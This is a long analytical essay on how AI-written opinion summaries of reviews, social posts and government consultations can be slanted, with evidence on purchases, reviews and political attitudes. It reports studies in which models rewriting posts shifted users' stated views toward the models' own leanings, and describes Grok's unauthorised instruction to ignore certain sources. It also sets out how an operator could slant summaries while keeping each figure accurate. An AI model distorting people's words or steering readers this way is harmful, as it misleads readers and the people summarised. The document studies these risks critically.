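Model developers have the widest reach of the three, because many operators may use the same model. They are also the least able to slant summaries for or against a particular target. A developer that wanted to help one brand of kettle would have to train the model to favour it without anyone noticing. A more realistic concern is that a model's general leanings, for example on political questions, may affect its summaries even when the operator asks for neutrality.

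Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether such leanings survive an instruction to preserve meaning. They gave nine language models posts and arguments by real people on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They asked the models either to improve a post or to turn an argument into one, while "keeping the user's voice and meaning". Classifiers then scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). If x is the score of the original and y the score of the new version, then:

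bias = y − x

The models moved most topics in a consistent direction, whereas random errors would have moved some texts up and others down, leaving the average bias close to zero. According to *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, a summary of the study by Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), the models tended to shift texts in favour of gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

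The main analysis left out texts that had changed sides completely, because a user would be unlikely to post them. The paper's appendix reports how often texts changed sides. The table gives the results on four topics for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study, and Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model from Google.

| Topic | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour to against | Gemma 3 12B: against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour to against |
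|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 18.8% | 0.9% | 60.8% | 0.4% |
| Gun control | 20.8% | 0.6% | 31.6% | 0.2% |
| Death penalty | 1.6% | 11.2% | 0.3% | 21.8% |
| Atheism | 3.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 19.3% |

One of the study's examples suggests how this can happen. Someone sarcastically called it alarming that ice was cracking in the summer and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Another model, Ministral 3 8B, turned this into a sincere warning about thinning Arctic ice with the hashtag "#ClimateAction". When a model misses a joke or has to expand a vague remark, it probably fills in whatever was most common in its training data.

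The researchers also asked each model to write a statement on each topic. The opinions in these statements were moderately correlated with the bias in the models' edits (r = 0.41), which suggests that a model's leanings affect how it rewrites other people's words. Atheism was an exception, because the models' statements favoured it but their edits tended to shift posts against it. An operator therefore can't check how a model will treat other people's opinions just by asking for its own.

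The models' errors on a given topic mostly go in one direction, so they could add up in a summary. Suppose that 60 of 100 posts oppose feminism and 40 support it, and that a summariser has GPT-5.6 Luna rewrite each post and then counts the two sides. At the rates in the table, about 11 of the opposing posts would become supportive and hardly any would change the other way. The summary would then show 51 per cent support.

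This only illustrates what could happen, because the study tested editing rather than summarising, and a summariser doesn't have to rewrite each post. The classifiers were also wrong about 18 per cent of the human-written texts on feminism, and may have misclassified cheerful, polished writing as supportive. Earlier studies did test summaries, of political tweets and parliamentary speeches, and also found that they tended to lean left.

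To check their method, Tsirtsis and colleagues added a sentence to Gemma's instructions saying that the model supported conservative or liberal views, and varied how strongly it was worded. The bias changed in the expected direction. On abortion, for example, Gemma's tendency to shift posts towards favouring it weakened and eventually reversed as the sentence became more conservative. This makes it less likely that the classifiers were responding only to style. It also shows that an operator can change or even reverse the leaning that a developer's training produced.

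Nothing in the study suggests that any developer wanted these biases. The models came from five families, made by companies in several countries, yet they mostly leaned the same way, which the researchers suggest may reflect overlapping training data. An operator therefore can't expect to remove a leaning just by switching to another company's model, but may be able to reduce it. For instance, GPT-5.6 Luna changed the side of anti-feminist posts less than a third as often as Gemma 3 12B.

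### The record of deliberate misuse

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an operator deliberately slanting an opinion summary to mislead readers. An operator that produces a positive-only summary does so deliberately, but not necessarily to make readers think nobody had complained. It is also not known whether anyone at Weibo wanted its summaries to be so positive.

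The nearest documented case involves the chatbot Grok. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune, Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking for approval, that the company had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk had not been involved. If this account is right, someone at the company intended the omission but the company's leaders did not. A similar instruction to an opinion summariser would remove one opinion from the input and leave no trace of that opinion in the summary.

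Three months later, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). These incidents show that a company's control over its own system can be loose. One employee may be able to change what a great many people read, and a company that ordered such a change could blame an employee.

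The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that operators behave well. Users caught the change in February because xAI lets the public read Grok's instructions, and the false claims in May were hard to miss. But most readers of a summary can't see the operator's instructions or tell what the summary has left out. Fake reviews are easier to document because sellers have to recruit strangers to write them, often in places where journalists and regulators can watch.

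## How a summary shapes beliefs about what most people think

A slanted summary can mislead only the people who believe it. The argument's third premise is that readers take a summary as a picture of what most people think, but "most people" can refer to two groups. A summary of posts about closing a street to cars describes the people who posted, while a resident who reads it probably wants to know what the rest of the city thinks.

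### Four layers of opinion

Public opinion, the opinions people post, the summary of those posts and the conclusion a reader draws from it can all differ from one another. Suppose the city in the street example has 100,000 adults, 55 per cent of whom favour the closure. As before, 1,000 people post, 400 in favour and 600 against, and a sampling program picks supporters' posts at twice the rate of opponents' posts.

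| Layer | Share in favour | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| What the public thinks | 55% | – |
| What the people who post say | 40% | Opponents are nearly twice as likely to post |
| What the summary reports | "Most people support the plan", from a sample with 57% in favour | The sampler prefers supporters' posts |
| What a reader concludes | 80% | The reader takes "most" to mean a large majority, and the posts to represent the city |

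The reader's figure is a guess, but a plausible one, since people tend to use "most" for large majorities.

The errors can offset each other. The sample's 57 per cent support is only two points away from public opinion because the sampler favours supporters, while opponents are more likely to post. A fair summary would have reported 40 per cent support and given residents a less accurate idea of what the city thinks. An investigator therefore can't tell whether a summary is slanted by comparing it with a poll, and even a fair summary can mislead a reader who mistakes it for one.

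People seem bad at allowing for the difference between those who post and everyone else. Lee, Neumann and colleagues report three studies with a total of 1,090 Americans in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*. On average, participants believed that 43 per cent of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments and that 47 per cent of Facebook users had shared false news. Data from the platforms show that very active groups, between 3 and 7 per cent of users, produce most such content.

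Those studies concerned bad behaviour, but readers could easily make the same mistake about opinions on an issue and assume that many comments come from many people. A summary that counts comments encourages this. If one opponent of the street closure writes 40 comments, a chart of positive and negative comments may count that person 40 times.

### Percentages and prose

*Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the premise. The study had 144 people read simulated online discussions of political topics, and compared an AI summary that briefly described the main narratives with one that showed what percentage of commenters agreed and disagreed.

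An unsigned review of the paper, CHI 2026 map's *Narratives and Perspectives*, describes more of the design. The participants lived in the United States. The language model GPT-4.5 wrote the comments for six Reddit-style threads, some civil and some toxic, in which commenters held strong views for or against the topic. Participants saw the summary before the comments and had a fixed time to read.

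Participants conformed more to the majority view when they saw the percentages than when they read only the comments. The narrative summaries made polarised threads seem balanced, and participants changed their opinions less.

A prose summary could give readers the wrong idea of what most people think. Suppose 80 of 100 comments oppose the street closure, and a summary reads, "Opponents worry about access for disabled drivers, while supporters look forward to cleaner air." Each side gets half the sentence, and a reader who infers an even split underestimates the opposition by 30 percentage points. Huang and colleagues' diversity score does not penalise this kind of false balance.

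Conforming to a majority can be reasonable. If 80 per cent of commenters oppose a plan, that is some evidence of a problem with it. But readers would presumably become just as doubtful about the plan if the percentage came from a sample weighted towards its opponents. A precise figure such as "57 per cent support the plan" looks more like a poll result than "most people" does.

Together, the two results suggest that an operator could slant summaries while keeping every sentence and number accurate. It could show percentages for threads in which the majority agrees with it, and describe the other threads in prose. Readers would feel pressure to conform to the majorities that the operator likes, and would assume that opinion in the other threads was evenly split. This is an inference, since the experiment compared formats and did not test a deliberate mixture of them.

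The experiment is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size outside the laboratory. Participants could read the comments as well as the summary, so they had a chance to correct a false impression. Many readers of real summaries skip the comments, so false balance could mislead them more. But people in an experiment probably pay more attention to a summary than people scrolling on their phones do. The CHI 2026 map review adds that comments from a language model lack the variety of real ones, and that the experiment did not cover longer-term exposure.

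### Vivid cases, visible comments and silence

Psychologists and communication researchers were studying how people judge what most others think long before language models could write summaries. Dolf Zillmann's exemplification theory holds that a few individual cases in a news report can shape the audience's view of an issue more than a general statement of how common such cases are.

In 1994, Hans-Bernd Brosius and Anke Bathelt published experiments with news reports that both stated what most people thought and quoted individuals. The balance of opinion among the people quoted strongly affected what the audience thought most people believed, while the report's statement about the majority had little effect. The quotations had a weaker effect on the audience's own opinions.

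If people read summaries in the same way, quotations could influence them more than an accurate count. A hotel summary might report that most guests complained about noise but quote two who slept well, which could make the noise seem like less of a problem. Another summary might report that most guests were happy but quote a parent whose child spent two nights in hospital, which could make illness seem much more common than it was.

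This appears to conflict with the finding that percentages are influential. One possible explanation is that a statement about the majority in a news report is one sentence among many, whereas a percentage breakdown stands apart from the text. If so, a number in a separate chart would correct a false impression better than the same number in a paragraph.

The comments people see can also change how much agreement they perceive. In a 2019 study by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, participants read blog posts that either accepted or rejected the scientific consensus on climate change, followed by comments that either endorsed or rejected the post. When the comments rejected a post, participants thought that fewer of its readers agreed with it, and this perceived agreement partly shaped their own beliefs. The study is indirect evidence about summaries, because participants read the comments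 themselves. But a summariser also determines which opinions a reader sees, and it can do so for thousands of comments at once.

People often misjudge what most people think, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most of the others hold a different one. For example, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found in 1993 that Princeton University students were, on average, less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student was.

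Gregg Sparkman and colleagues found a much larger error in 2022. Between 66 and 80 per cent of Americans supported major climate policies, but on average people estimated that support at only 37 to 43 per cent. Readers who misjudge public opinion this badly can hardly rely on their own estimates to check a slanted summary. But an accurate summary could reduce their error, which is a good reason to show percentages when the people who posted are reasonably representative.

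False beliefs about the majority may also change who speaks. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German political scientist, argued in 1974 that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their side then looks even smaller, which silences more of them. She called this the spiral of silence. In the street example, a summary that wrongly reported majority support could discourage opponents from posting. If enough of them stopped, the next summary could report majority support and accurately reflect the posts it summarised.

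The evidence suggests that people are more willing to express an opinion when they think others share it, but the effect is usually weak. In 2018 Jörg Matthes and colleagues combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. They found a correlation of about 0.10 between how much support people perceived for their opinion and how willing they were to express it. Perceived support therefore accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in willingness to speak.

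Experiments have produced mixed results on whether AI summaries affect participation. In the study by Govers and colleagues, neither kind of summary significantly affected people's willingness to join a discussion, although the tone of the thread did. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in simulated social media environments where summaries had both effects. Lower engagement leaves fewer comments for the next summary, but it makes that summary less representative only if people on one side withdraw more than people on the other.

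### When readers have other evidence

One objection is that people don't rely on summaries to learn what others think. They see opinion polls, talk to friends and neighbours, and notice how many votes a comment has received. Someone who has followed polling on abortion for years is unlikely to change their idea of national opinion because of one summary of a comment thread. Shoppers also have good evidence, since review pages usually show how many customers gave each star rating.

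This objection is convincing for national questions that pollsters ask regularly, but much less so for the subjects that many opinion summaries cover. Polls about a single street are rare, and there are none about a hashtag that appeared this morning. Star ratings for a kettle show how satisfied customers were overall, but not how many received one with a broken lid.

Other cues can be as unrepresentative as the summary. A cyclist's friends may be mostly cyclists. Votes on a comment depend on who visited the thread and which comments the platform put at the top. Good evidence helps only if people know about it. The research on climate policy shows how wrong people can be about public opinion, even on a question that pollsters have studied for years.

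A summary can also influence readers without changing their beliefs about what most people think. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that search summaries changed readers' attitudes, even though these summaries report information about a topic rather than how many people hold each opinion.

### Officials as readers

When a government summarises a public consultation, those advising on the decision or making it may get a wrong idea of what most people think. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that automated summaries of public comments determine what institutions come to know. The British government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025).

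Their team, the government's Incubator for AI, built a tool called Consult to analyse the responses. It has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments. The UK government plans to offer it to every central department from 2027, subject to further testing.

*Consult*, a public record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes how the tool worked in May 2025. A language model first labels each written answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then finds topics in batches of answers, merges similar topics and rewords them to remove any sign of approval or disapproval. Finally, it assigns topics to each answer, and officials see the counts on a dashboard.

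The neutral wording avoids prejudging an argument, but it can also group opposite opinions together. In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, for example, "freedom of choice" could cover both people who think a ban would restrict choice and people who think advertising already does. Officials would also need the agreement labels to tell them apart.

Makinson and colleagues tested the tool Consult on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers. Six officials divided the responses among themselves and corrected the topics it had assigned. They changed nothing in 60 per cent of the responses. The average F1 score, which here measures how well the tool's topics matched the corrected ones, was 0.76. In an earlier evaluation, the score was 0.81 when two human reviewers' topics were compared with each other.

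The officials saw the tool's answers before giving their own, which probably raised its score, because accepting a plausible label is easier than thinking of a missing one. The evaluators were also testing their own team's product, although they published many of its errors.

The UK government announced "nearly identical results" from the Consult tool and from officials. For one question, however, the officials' corrections changed which theme was most common. Consult assigned theme A to 318 responses and theme B to 277. After the corrections, A had 250 and B had 329. Makinson and colleagues treat this difference as minor because no theme moved more than one place in the ranking, and for many purposes it is. In two other questions, one of the 16 themes moved five places.

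Officials mostly corrected omissions, adding a theme 1,671 times and removing one 763 times. They used the label "Other", for points that fitted none of the themes, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they removed "No Reason Given". Consult had apparently recorded some people as giving no reason when they had given one.

Officials used some of the "Other" labels by mistake or to mark negative comments. They later felt that most of the missing points had been in Consult's longer list of themes, before it was shortened. Similarly, in the kettle example, whether the broken lid appeared at all depended on how a system grouped complaints. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also found that summaries tended to under-represent unusual opinions.

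A much larger trial involved more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240. It also says the tool helped speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the industry's regulator.

Consult's F1 scores against two groups of experts were 0.79 and 0.82, compared with 0.74 between the groups. This is good evidence that it sorted responses about as consistently as people do. According to the announcement, Consult also agreed with one or both groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. That comparison favours Consult, because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

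Experts spent 22 hours checking the results. In Scotland, the median check took 23 seconds. At that speed, one person could check about 3,400 responses in 22 hours. If 22 hours is the total working time, the experts cannot have checked most of the 50,000 responses with the same care. The team separately reviewed stakeholders' responses in detail by hand, so members of the public may have depended more on the software than organisations did.

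Of Consult's outputs, its labels for agreement matter most to what readers believe the majority thinks. In an earlier test, the labels matched a senior adviser's judgement about 85 per cent of the time, which DSIT describes as comparable to human reviewers. The effect of the errors depends on their direction. Suppose 450 of 1,000 respondents agree with a proposal. If the tool mislabels 15 per cent of the responses on each side, it will report 46.5 per cent agreement, which is nearly right. If all 150 mistakes turn disagreement into agreement, it will report 60 per cent. DSIT published only the overall rate. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that when models rewrote posts on contested topics, their errors mostly went in one direction, so errors in labelling may not cancel out either.

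Officials have some protection against a misleading summary. A consultation isn't a vote, so they can give weight to a good argument even if only one person makes it. Many consultations also include multiple-choice questions, which officials can count without a language model, though the count will be unreliable if the responses are.

Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, quotes the Mirror's report of a University of Edinburgh study of a British consultation on vaping. The consultation received 118,756 responses in 2023, and the health department identified 76 per cent of them as fraudulent. Almost all of the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes in the multiple-choice questions, while 79.6 per cent of the valid responses supported them. If every fraudulent response had opposed the restrictions, an unfiltered count would have shown only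 about 19 per cent support. Without the department's check, even an accurate summary of the responses would have misled ministers about what most genuine respondents thought.

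## Effects on purchases and on later reviews

A false idea of what most customers think matters to a shop only if it changes what people buy, and the argument's fourth premise is that it does. Shopping is a good setting for testing this because researchers can watch what people choose after reading different texts, and buyers often leave ratings that show how they felt about their choice afterwards.

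### Changing the tone of a review

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models change the tone of a review when summarizing it and whether those changes affect buyers. Each summary covered a single text, so the study is only indirect evidence about summaries of many opinions.

Six models summarised 1,000 long Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled every original and every summary as positive, negative or neutral. The framing score is the share of the n summaries whose label differs from the original's:

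framing change = (1/n) × Σᵢ I(label of original i ≠ label of summary i)

I equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The researchers also measured primacy bias, which here means drawing too heavily on the beginning of a text. They cut each original into thirds and scored how closely each third matched the summary in meaning. A summary counted as biased if its similarity to the beginning, b, exceeded its similarity to the middle, m, by more than 0.05:

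primacy bias = (1/n) × Σᵢ I(bᵢ > mᵢ + 0.05)

| Model | Framing change, Amazon reviews | Framing change, interviews | Primacy bias, Amazon reviews | Primacy bias, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
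| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

Across both kinds of text, the averages are 26.42 per cent for framing changes and 10.12 per cent for primacy bias. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gave 21.86 and 5.94 per cent, because it did not include Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B.

All six models are old by late-2026 standards. The training data for Llama-3-8B, for example, ended in March 2023. But the two newest models, both from 2025, had the highest rates of primacy bias, so newer models were not necessarily less prone to it.

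Some of the framing changes may be labelling errors. In replies to their peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's judgements matched customers' star ratings for 92 per cent of 500 Amazon reviews. If it mislabelled 8 per cent of originals and, independently, 8 per cent of summaries, about 15 per cent of pairs would seem to change even if none did. That is close to the Amazon figures for GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models. But a summary repeats much of the review, so the errors are probably not independent, and the share of pairs wrongly counted as changed should be lower.

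A summary can also get a different sentiment label from its review because it was edited well. One customer liked a Samsung tablet's apps and wallpapers but found its storage too small and returned it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. A shopper might well think the summary conveyed the customer's verdict more clearly. A peer reviewer objected that the study had no comparison with human summarisers, who might change the tone just as often. Alessa and colleagues accepted the objection, but replied that people could not write summaries on such a scale, so what matters is whether the models' biases are acceptable.

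The researchers' experiment on buyers used only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people chose to buy 83.7 per cent of the time after reading a summary, compared with 52.3 per cent after reading an original. They were also willing to pay 4.5 per cent more after reading a summary.

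The paper's abstract describes this as "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is about 31 percentage points, which makes a purchase 60 per cent more likely. The reported test statistic implies roughly 700 decisions, or about ten per person. One person's decisions tend to be similar, so this is weaker evidence than decisions from 700 separate shoppers, but a gap this large would probably still be statistically significant in a test that accounted for that similarity.

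The result doesn't mean that ordinary summaries raise sales by nearly that much. In the earlier version of Alessa and colleagues' paper, which breaks down the changes for four of the models, only about 4 per cent of the Amazon summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. If each of those raised the chance of a purchase by 31 percentage points and no other summary had any effect, the average increase would be little more than one point. The models also made many reviews sound less favourable. GPT-3.5-turbo made 8.1 per cent of reviews less favourable and 7.9 per cent more favourable, while Phi-3-mini made 23.8 per cent less favourable and 10.7 per cent more favourable.

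The selection, however, makes the experiment more relevant to the argument about misuse, because the researchers kept only summaries that flattered the product, as a shop with a motive to do so could.

### Summaries of many reviews

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used summaries in Amazon's format, which are closer to what shoppers see. Its 278 American participants imagined buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, they read a description, then the AI summary and some customer reviews, in either order. At each stage they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes conflicted.

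In this experiment, positive summaries made people more favourable and negative ones made them less so, with negative summaries having the larger effect. Summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When a summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. Amazon puts its summary above the reviews, where the experiment suggests it has the most influence, and shoppers who read only the summary miss the text most likely to correct it.

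The slant in this experiment was extreme. The researchers made a negative version of a real summary by reversing each point, so that the camera's autofocus was described as slow instead of fast. Writing "some" instead of "many" would presumably have a smaller effect. The purchases were also imaginary, as they were in Alessa and colleagues' study.

*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com in which an AI summary of reviews increased purchase rates. Users spent less effort on detailed reviews and looked at more hotels. This shows that summaries can affect what people buy, but not that a slanted summary sells more than a fair one. The researchers also found that customers preferred summaries that were objective, concise and easy to read.

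### After the sale

*AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of hotel ratings on Ctrip, a Chinese travel site, after it introduced review summaries. Yujie Wang and colleagues published the study in the August 2026 issue of *Tourism Management*. Ctrip began adding summaries for selected hotels in late 2023, at different times in different cities. The researchers used reviews from five cities to compare changes in ratings at hotels that already had summaries with changes at hotels that had not yet received them.

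After the summaries appeared, average ratings fell and became more varied. The researchers interpret this as a sign that guests were less satisfied with their decision to book. In a separate randomised experiment, people who read positively slanted summaries expected more from their trip. The slant had little effect on expectations about things a traveller can check, such as distance, and a larger effect on expectations about qualities that guests have to experience, such as service.

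The explanation is that people judge a stay against what they expected. Two guests might have the same adequate room, which each would rate 3 out of 5 if they had read nothing beforehand. The guest who expected a 3 is content, but the one who expected a 5 feels let down and may give it a 2. A flattering summary may also attract people whom the hotel doesn't suit, such as light sleepers who would have stayed away if they had known about the noise. Their low ratings, alongside the usual high ones from other guests, would explain why ratings became more varied.

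Disappointed buyers write reviews, which limits what anyone can gain from slanting a summary. But the evidence linking slanted summaries to worse later reviews is incomplete. The Ctrip data compare hotels with and without summaries, not slanted summaries with fair ones, and the experiment measured expectations before a trip but not ratings after it.

*"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. It compared reviews of the same hotels on Tripadvisor, which had introduced summaries, and on Expedia. Ratings on Tripadvisor rose and became less varied, mainly because fewer guests reported unsatisfactory stays. The researchers conclude that the summaries helped people find hotels that suited them. The improvement was greater for hotels that guests had been more uncertain about, and where the summary drew on more reviews or was easier to read.

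Both results could be right if Tripadvisor's summaries were informative enough to warn a light sleeper about noise and Ctrip's were too flattering to do so. But neither study compared the two companies' summaries, and ratings depend on who writes reviews as well as on how guests feel.

### How one summary shapes the next

That second possibility appears in another paper by the same team on Tripadvisor and Expedia, *The Effect of Review Summary* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The paper again found higher ratings on Tripadvisor, but also fewer and shorter reviews. The missing reviews were mainly strongly negative ones, especially of lower-status hotels. Some unhappy guests may have decided that the summary already made their point, in which case average ratings could rise even if guests' stays were no better.

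The two papers also seem to disagree about whether reviewers imitate AI summaries. In *The Effect of Review Summary*, inexperienced users wrote reviews that resembled the AI summary. *"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality* reports no such imitation, and cites improvements in the hotels' performance as further evidence that guests were better matched.

Other studies disagree on whether later reviews become narrower or richer. Nordqvist also describes a 2026 study of hotels in Singapore, published in the journal *Decision Support Systems*. *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines two leading Chinese travel platforms.

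| Platform | Number of new reviews | Content of new reviews | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripadvisor, compared with Expedia | Fell | Shorter, and more like the summary among inexperienced users | Rose |
| Tripadvisor in Singapore | Fell by 27.5% | Longer and more specific | Fell slightly |
| Two Chinese travel platforms | – | Less like existing reviews | – |

Zhou and colleagues think reviewers try to avoid repeating what a summary already covers. When a platform summarised only text, more reviewers combined text with photographs, and those who wrote only text included more new information. When the summary covered both text and images, more reviewers returned to text alone, and the photographs that others posted became more novel.

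These findings may describe different reviewers. A newcomer who doesn't know what a review should contain might copy the summary, while a regular contributor might look for something to add. The change in Singapore could also come partly from some people no longer writing reviews. If people who used to post "Great hotel!" stop, the average review gets longer even though nobody is writing more. That would fit the Singapore finding that highly rated reviews declined the most, but it makes it harder to explain the contrast with Cheng and colleagues' study, in which negative reviews were missing.

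The changes affect future summaries through a loop that Quan and Shen illustrate with a diagram. A summary condenses one customer's review, another customer reads the summary and writes a review, and the next summary draws on that review too. The loop can correct a slant or strengthen it, depending on which customers write reviews.

In the kettle example, 70 of 200 reviewers reported a broken lid, and the gentler summary mentioned only "some" problems. Suppose n new buyers write reviews and a share q of them complain about the lid. The prevalence of the complaint is then:

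(70 + qn) / (200 + n)

If buyers feel misled and half of the new reviews mention the lid, the share of all reviews that mention it rises from 35 to 40 per cent after 100 new reviews and to 45 per cent after 400. If the summary makes complaining seem pointless or unusual, so that only a fifth of new reviews mention the lid, the share falls to 30 per cent after 100 and 25 per cent after 400. The word "some" would then describe the reviews more accurately than it did at the start, although the lids would break just as often.

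Even the correcting version is slow, because if one buyer in 20 writes a review, the shop sells 8,000 kettles before the 400 reviews arrive. Using only recent reviews, as Tripadvisor does, would let new complaints affect the summary sooner. But new complaints don't help much if the operator is slanting the summary on purpose, since it can play them down too. The average star rating is a better safeguard, because the shop can't change it by rewording the summary.

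A harsh summary may be harder to correct than a flattering one. If an operator exaggerates complaints about a rival's kettle, shoppers who are put off don't buy it and never learn that it is good. Those who buy it anyway may be pleasantly surprised, but there are fewer of them to write favorable reviews. Wang, Goyal and colleagues found that negative summaries have a larger effect than positive ones, which makes negative slant more worrying.

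Nordqvist notes that neither the Ctrip study nor the Singapore study followed the whole loop over a long period. The loop is plausible, but its usual direction is unknown.

### Whether a slant pays

Platforms have a commercial reason to keep summaries fair, because customers who feel misled may shop elsewhere. Amazon says it wants customers to feel confident in a decision "even if that decision is not to make the purchase". Booking.com told PhocusWire that its summaries present both positive and negative themes. Both companies are describing their own products, but there is evidence that they benefit from trust. In experiments reported in *Unpacking the impact of AI vs. human-generated review summary* (Jia, Chi and Chi, 2024), people trusted hotel summaries more when a person rather than an AI had written them, and the extra trust made them more willing to book.

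A fair summary can also be good for business. *How AI-Generated Summaries of Reviews are Reshaping E-Commerce With Competing Retailers?*, by Li, Li and colleagues, uses an economic model that separates two benefits to shoppers, less time spent reading and better-informed decisions. A slanted summary still saves time, so shoppers may keep using it for a while even if it makes their decisions worse.

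A slanted summary can bring in profit before customers lose trust in the shop. Suppose it sells 20 extra kettles at a profit of $10 each, and a regular customer is worth $100 in future profit. The shop gains $200 at once but loses it if two regular customers leave for good. If the reviews are a fair guide, the lids on about seven of the 20 kettles will break, so the shop may well lose two customers. A large shop with many regular customers should therefore be wary of this kind of slant. A manufacturer that sells each household one kettle every ten years has much less to lose. Zhai and Ching found that products with suspicious reviews rose in Amazon's sales rankings, which suggests that such sellers can benefit from summaries.

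Customers misled by a selective summary may not blame the platform that published it. If a product's lid breaks, the buyer will probably blame the manufacturer, and a guest in a noisy room will probably blame the hotel. A booking site paid per reservation could then keep its commission while the hotel gets the bad rating. Publicity such as the Which? investigation of Tripadvisor can direct blame at the platform, but only after somebody has compared the summaries with the reviews.

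A company may also fail to notice the harm a misleading summary does. Nordqvist warns that a platform may judge a summary by clicks and completed reservations, which come long before complaints or lost customers. A shop that tests 20 summaries and keeps the one that sells the most would therefore count it as a success even if it was misleading.

The trust objection is weakest when a slant leaves no buyer disappointed. If two kettles are equally good and the shop earns more from one, it can describe that one a little more warmly. Buyers get a kettle that works, so they have no reason to complain or shop elsewhere, and only the rival manufacturer loses. Summaries tailored to each reader could make this steering more precise. Lighthouse, a market intelligence company, told PhocusWire that it already serves different hotel review summaries to different travellers. A booking site could use the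 same technique to warn a light sleeper about noise, or to leave out the noise and secure the booking.

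## Effects on political attitudes

The argument's fourth premise is harder to establish for public issues than for shopping. Shoppers choosing a kettle have good reason to care what other customers think of it. But when people decide whether a city should close a street to cars, they may already have reasons of their own, such as a child with asthma or a shop that needs deliveries, and may care much less what strangers posted.

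The evidence is also less direct. An opinion summary can influence people by showing them what most others think and by including only some arguments. Most experiments on public issues have tested only the second effect, because they used summaries of information, such as search results or historical events.

### One-sided summaries of mixed evidence

The search experiment in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* used summaries of information. In April 2025, the researchers showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results on one of four debated health topics: raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone who got the same topic saw the same 12 results in random order. Four results described benefits, four harms, and four were neutral.

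About four-fifths of the participants also saw an AI summary, either at the top of the page or in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written it from those same 12 results in about 100 words, after being instructed to stress only the benefits or only the harms. The control group saw the results without a summary. The summaries added no information, so any effect had to come from selection, emphasis and repetition. The experiment is therefore a fairly close test of selective opinion summaries, although it used summaries of evidence rather than of opinions.

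Participants then used six-point scales to rate their attitude (whether drinking raw milk is good or bad, for example), their intentions (how likely they were to drink it) and their support for a related policy, such as restricting its sale. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. With a d of 0.25, about 60 per cent of those who saw the summary would be further towards its side than the average person in the control group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

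| Outcome | Shift towards a summary of benefits (d) | Shift towards a summary of harms (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intentions | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Policy support | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

Attitudes moved by just under 0.4 points in either direction. Only the summaries of harms had a significant effect on intentions and policy support, but the differences between the two kinds of summary could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that one-sided warnings are more persuasive than one-sided praise.

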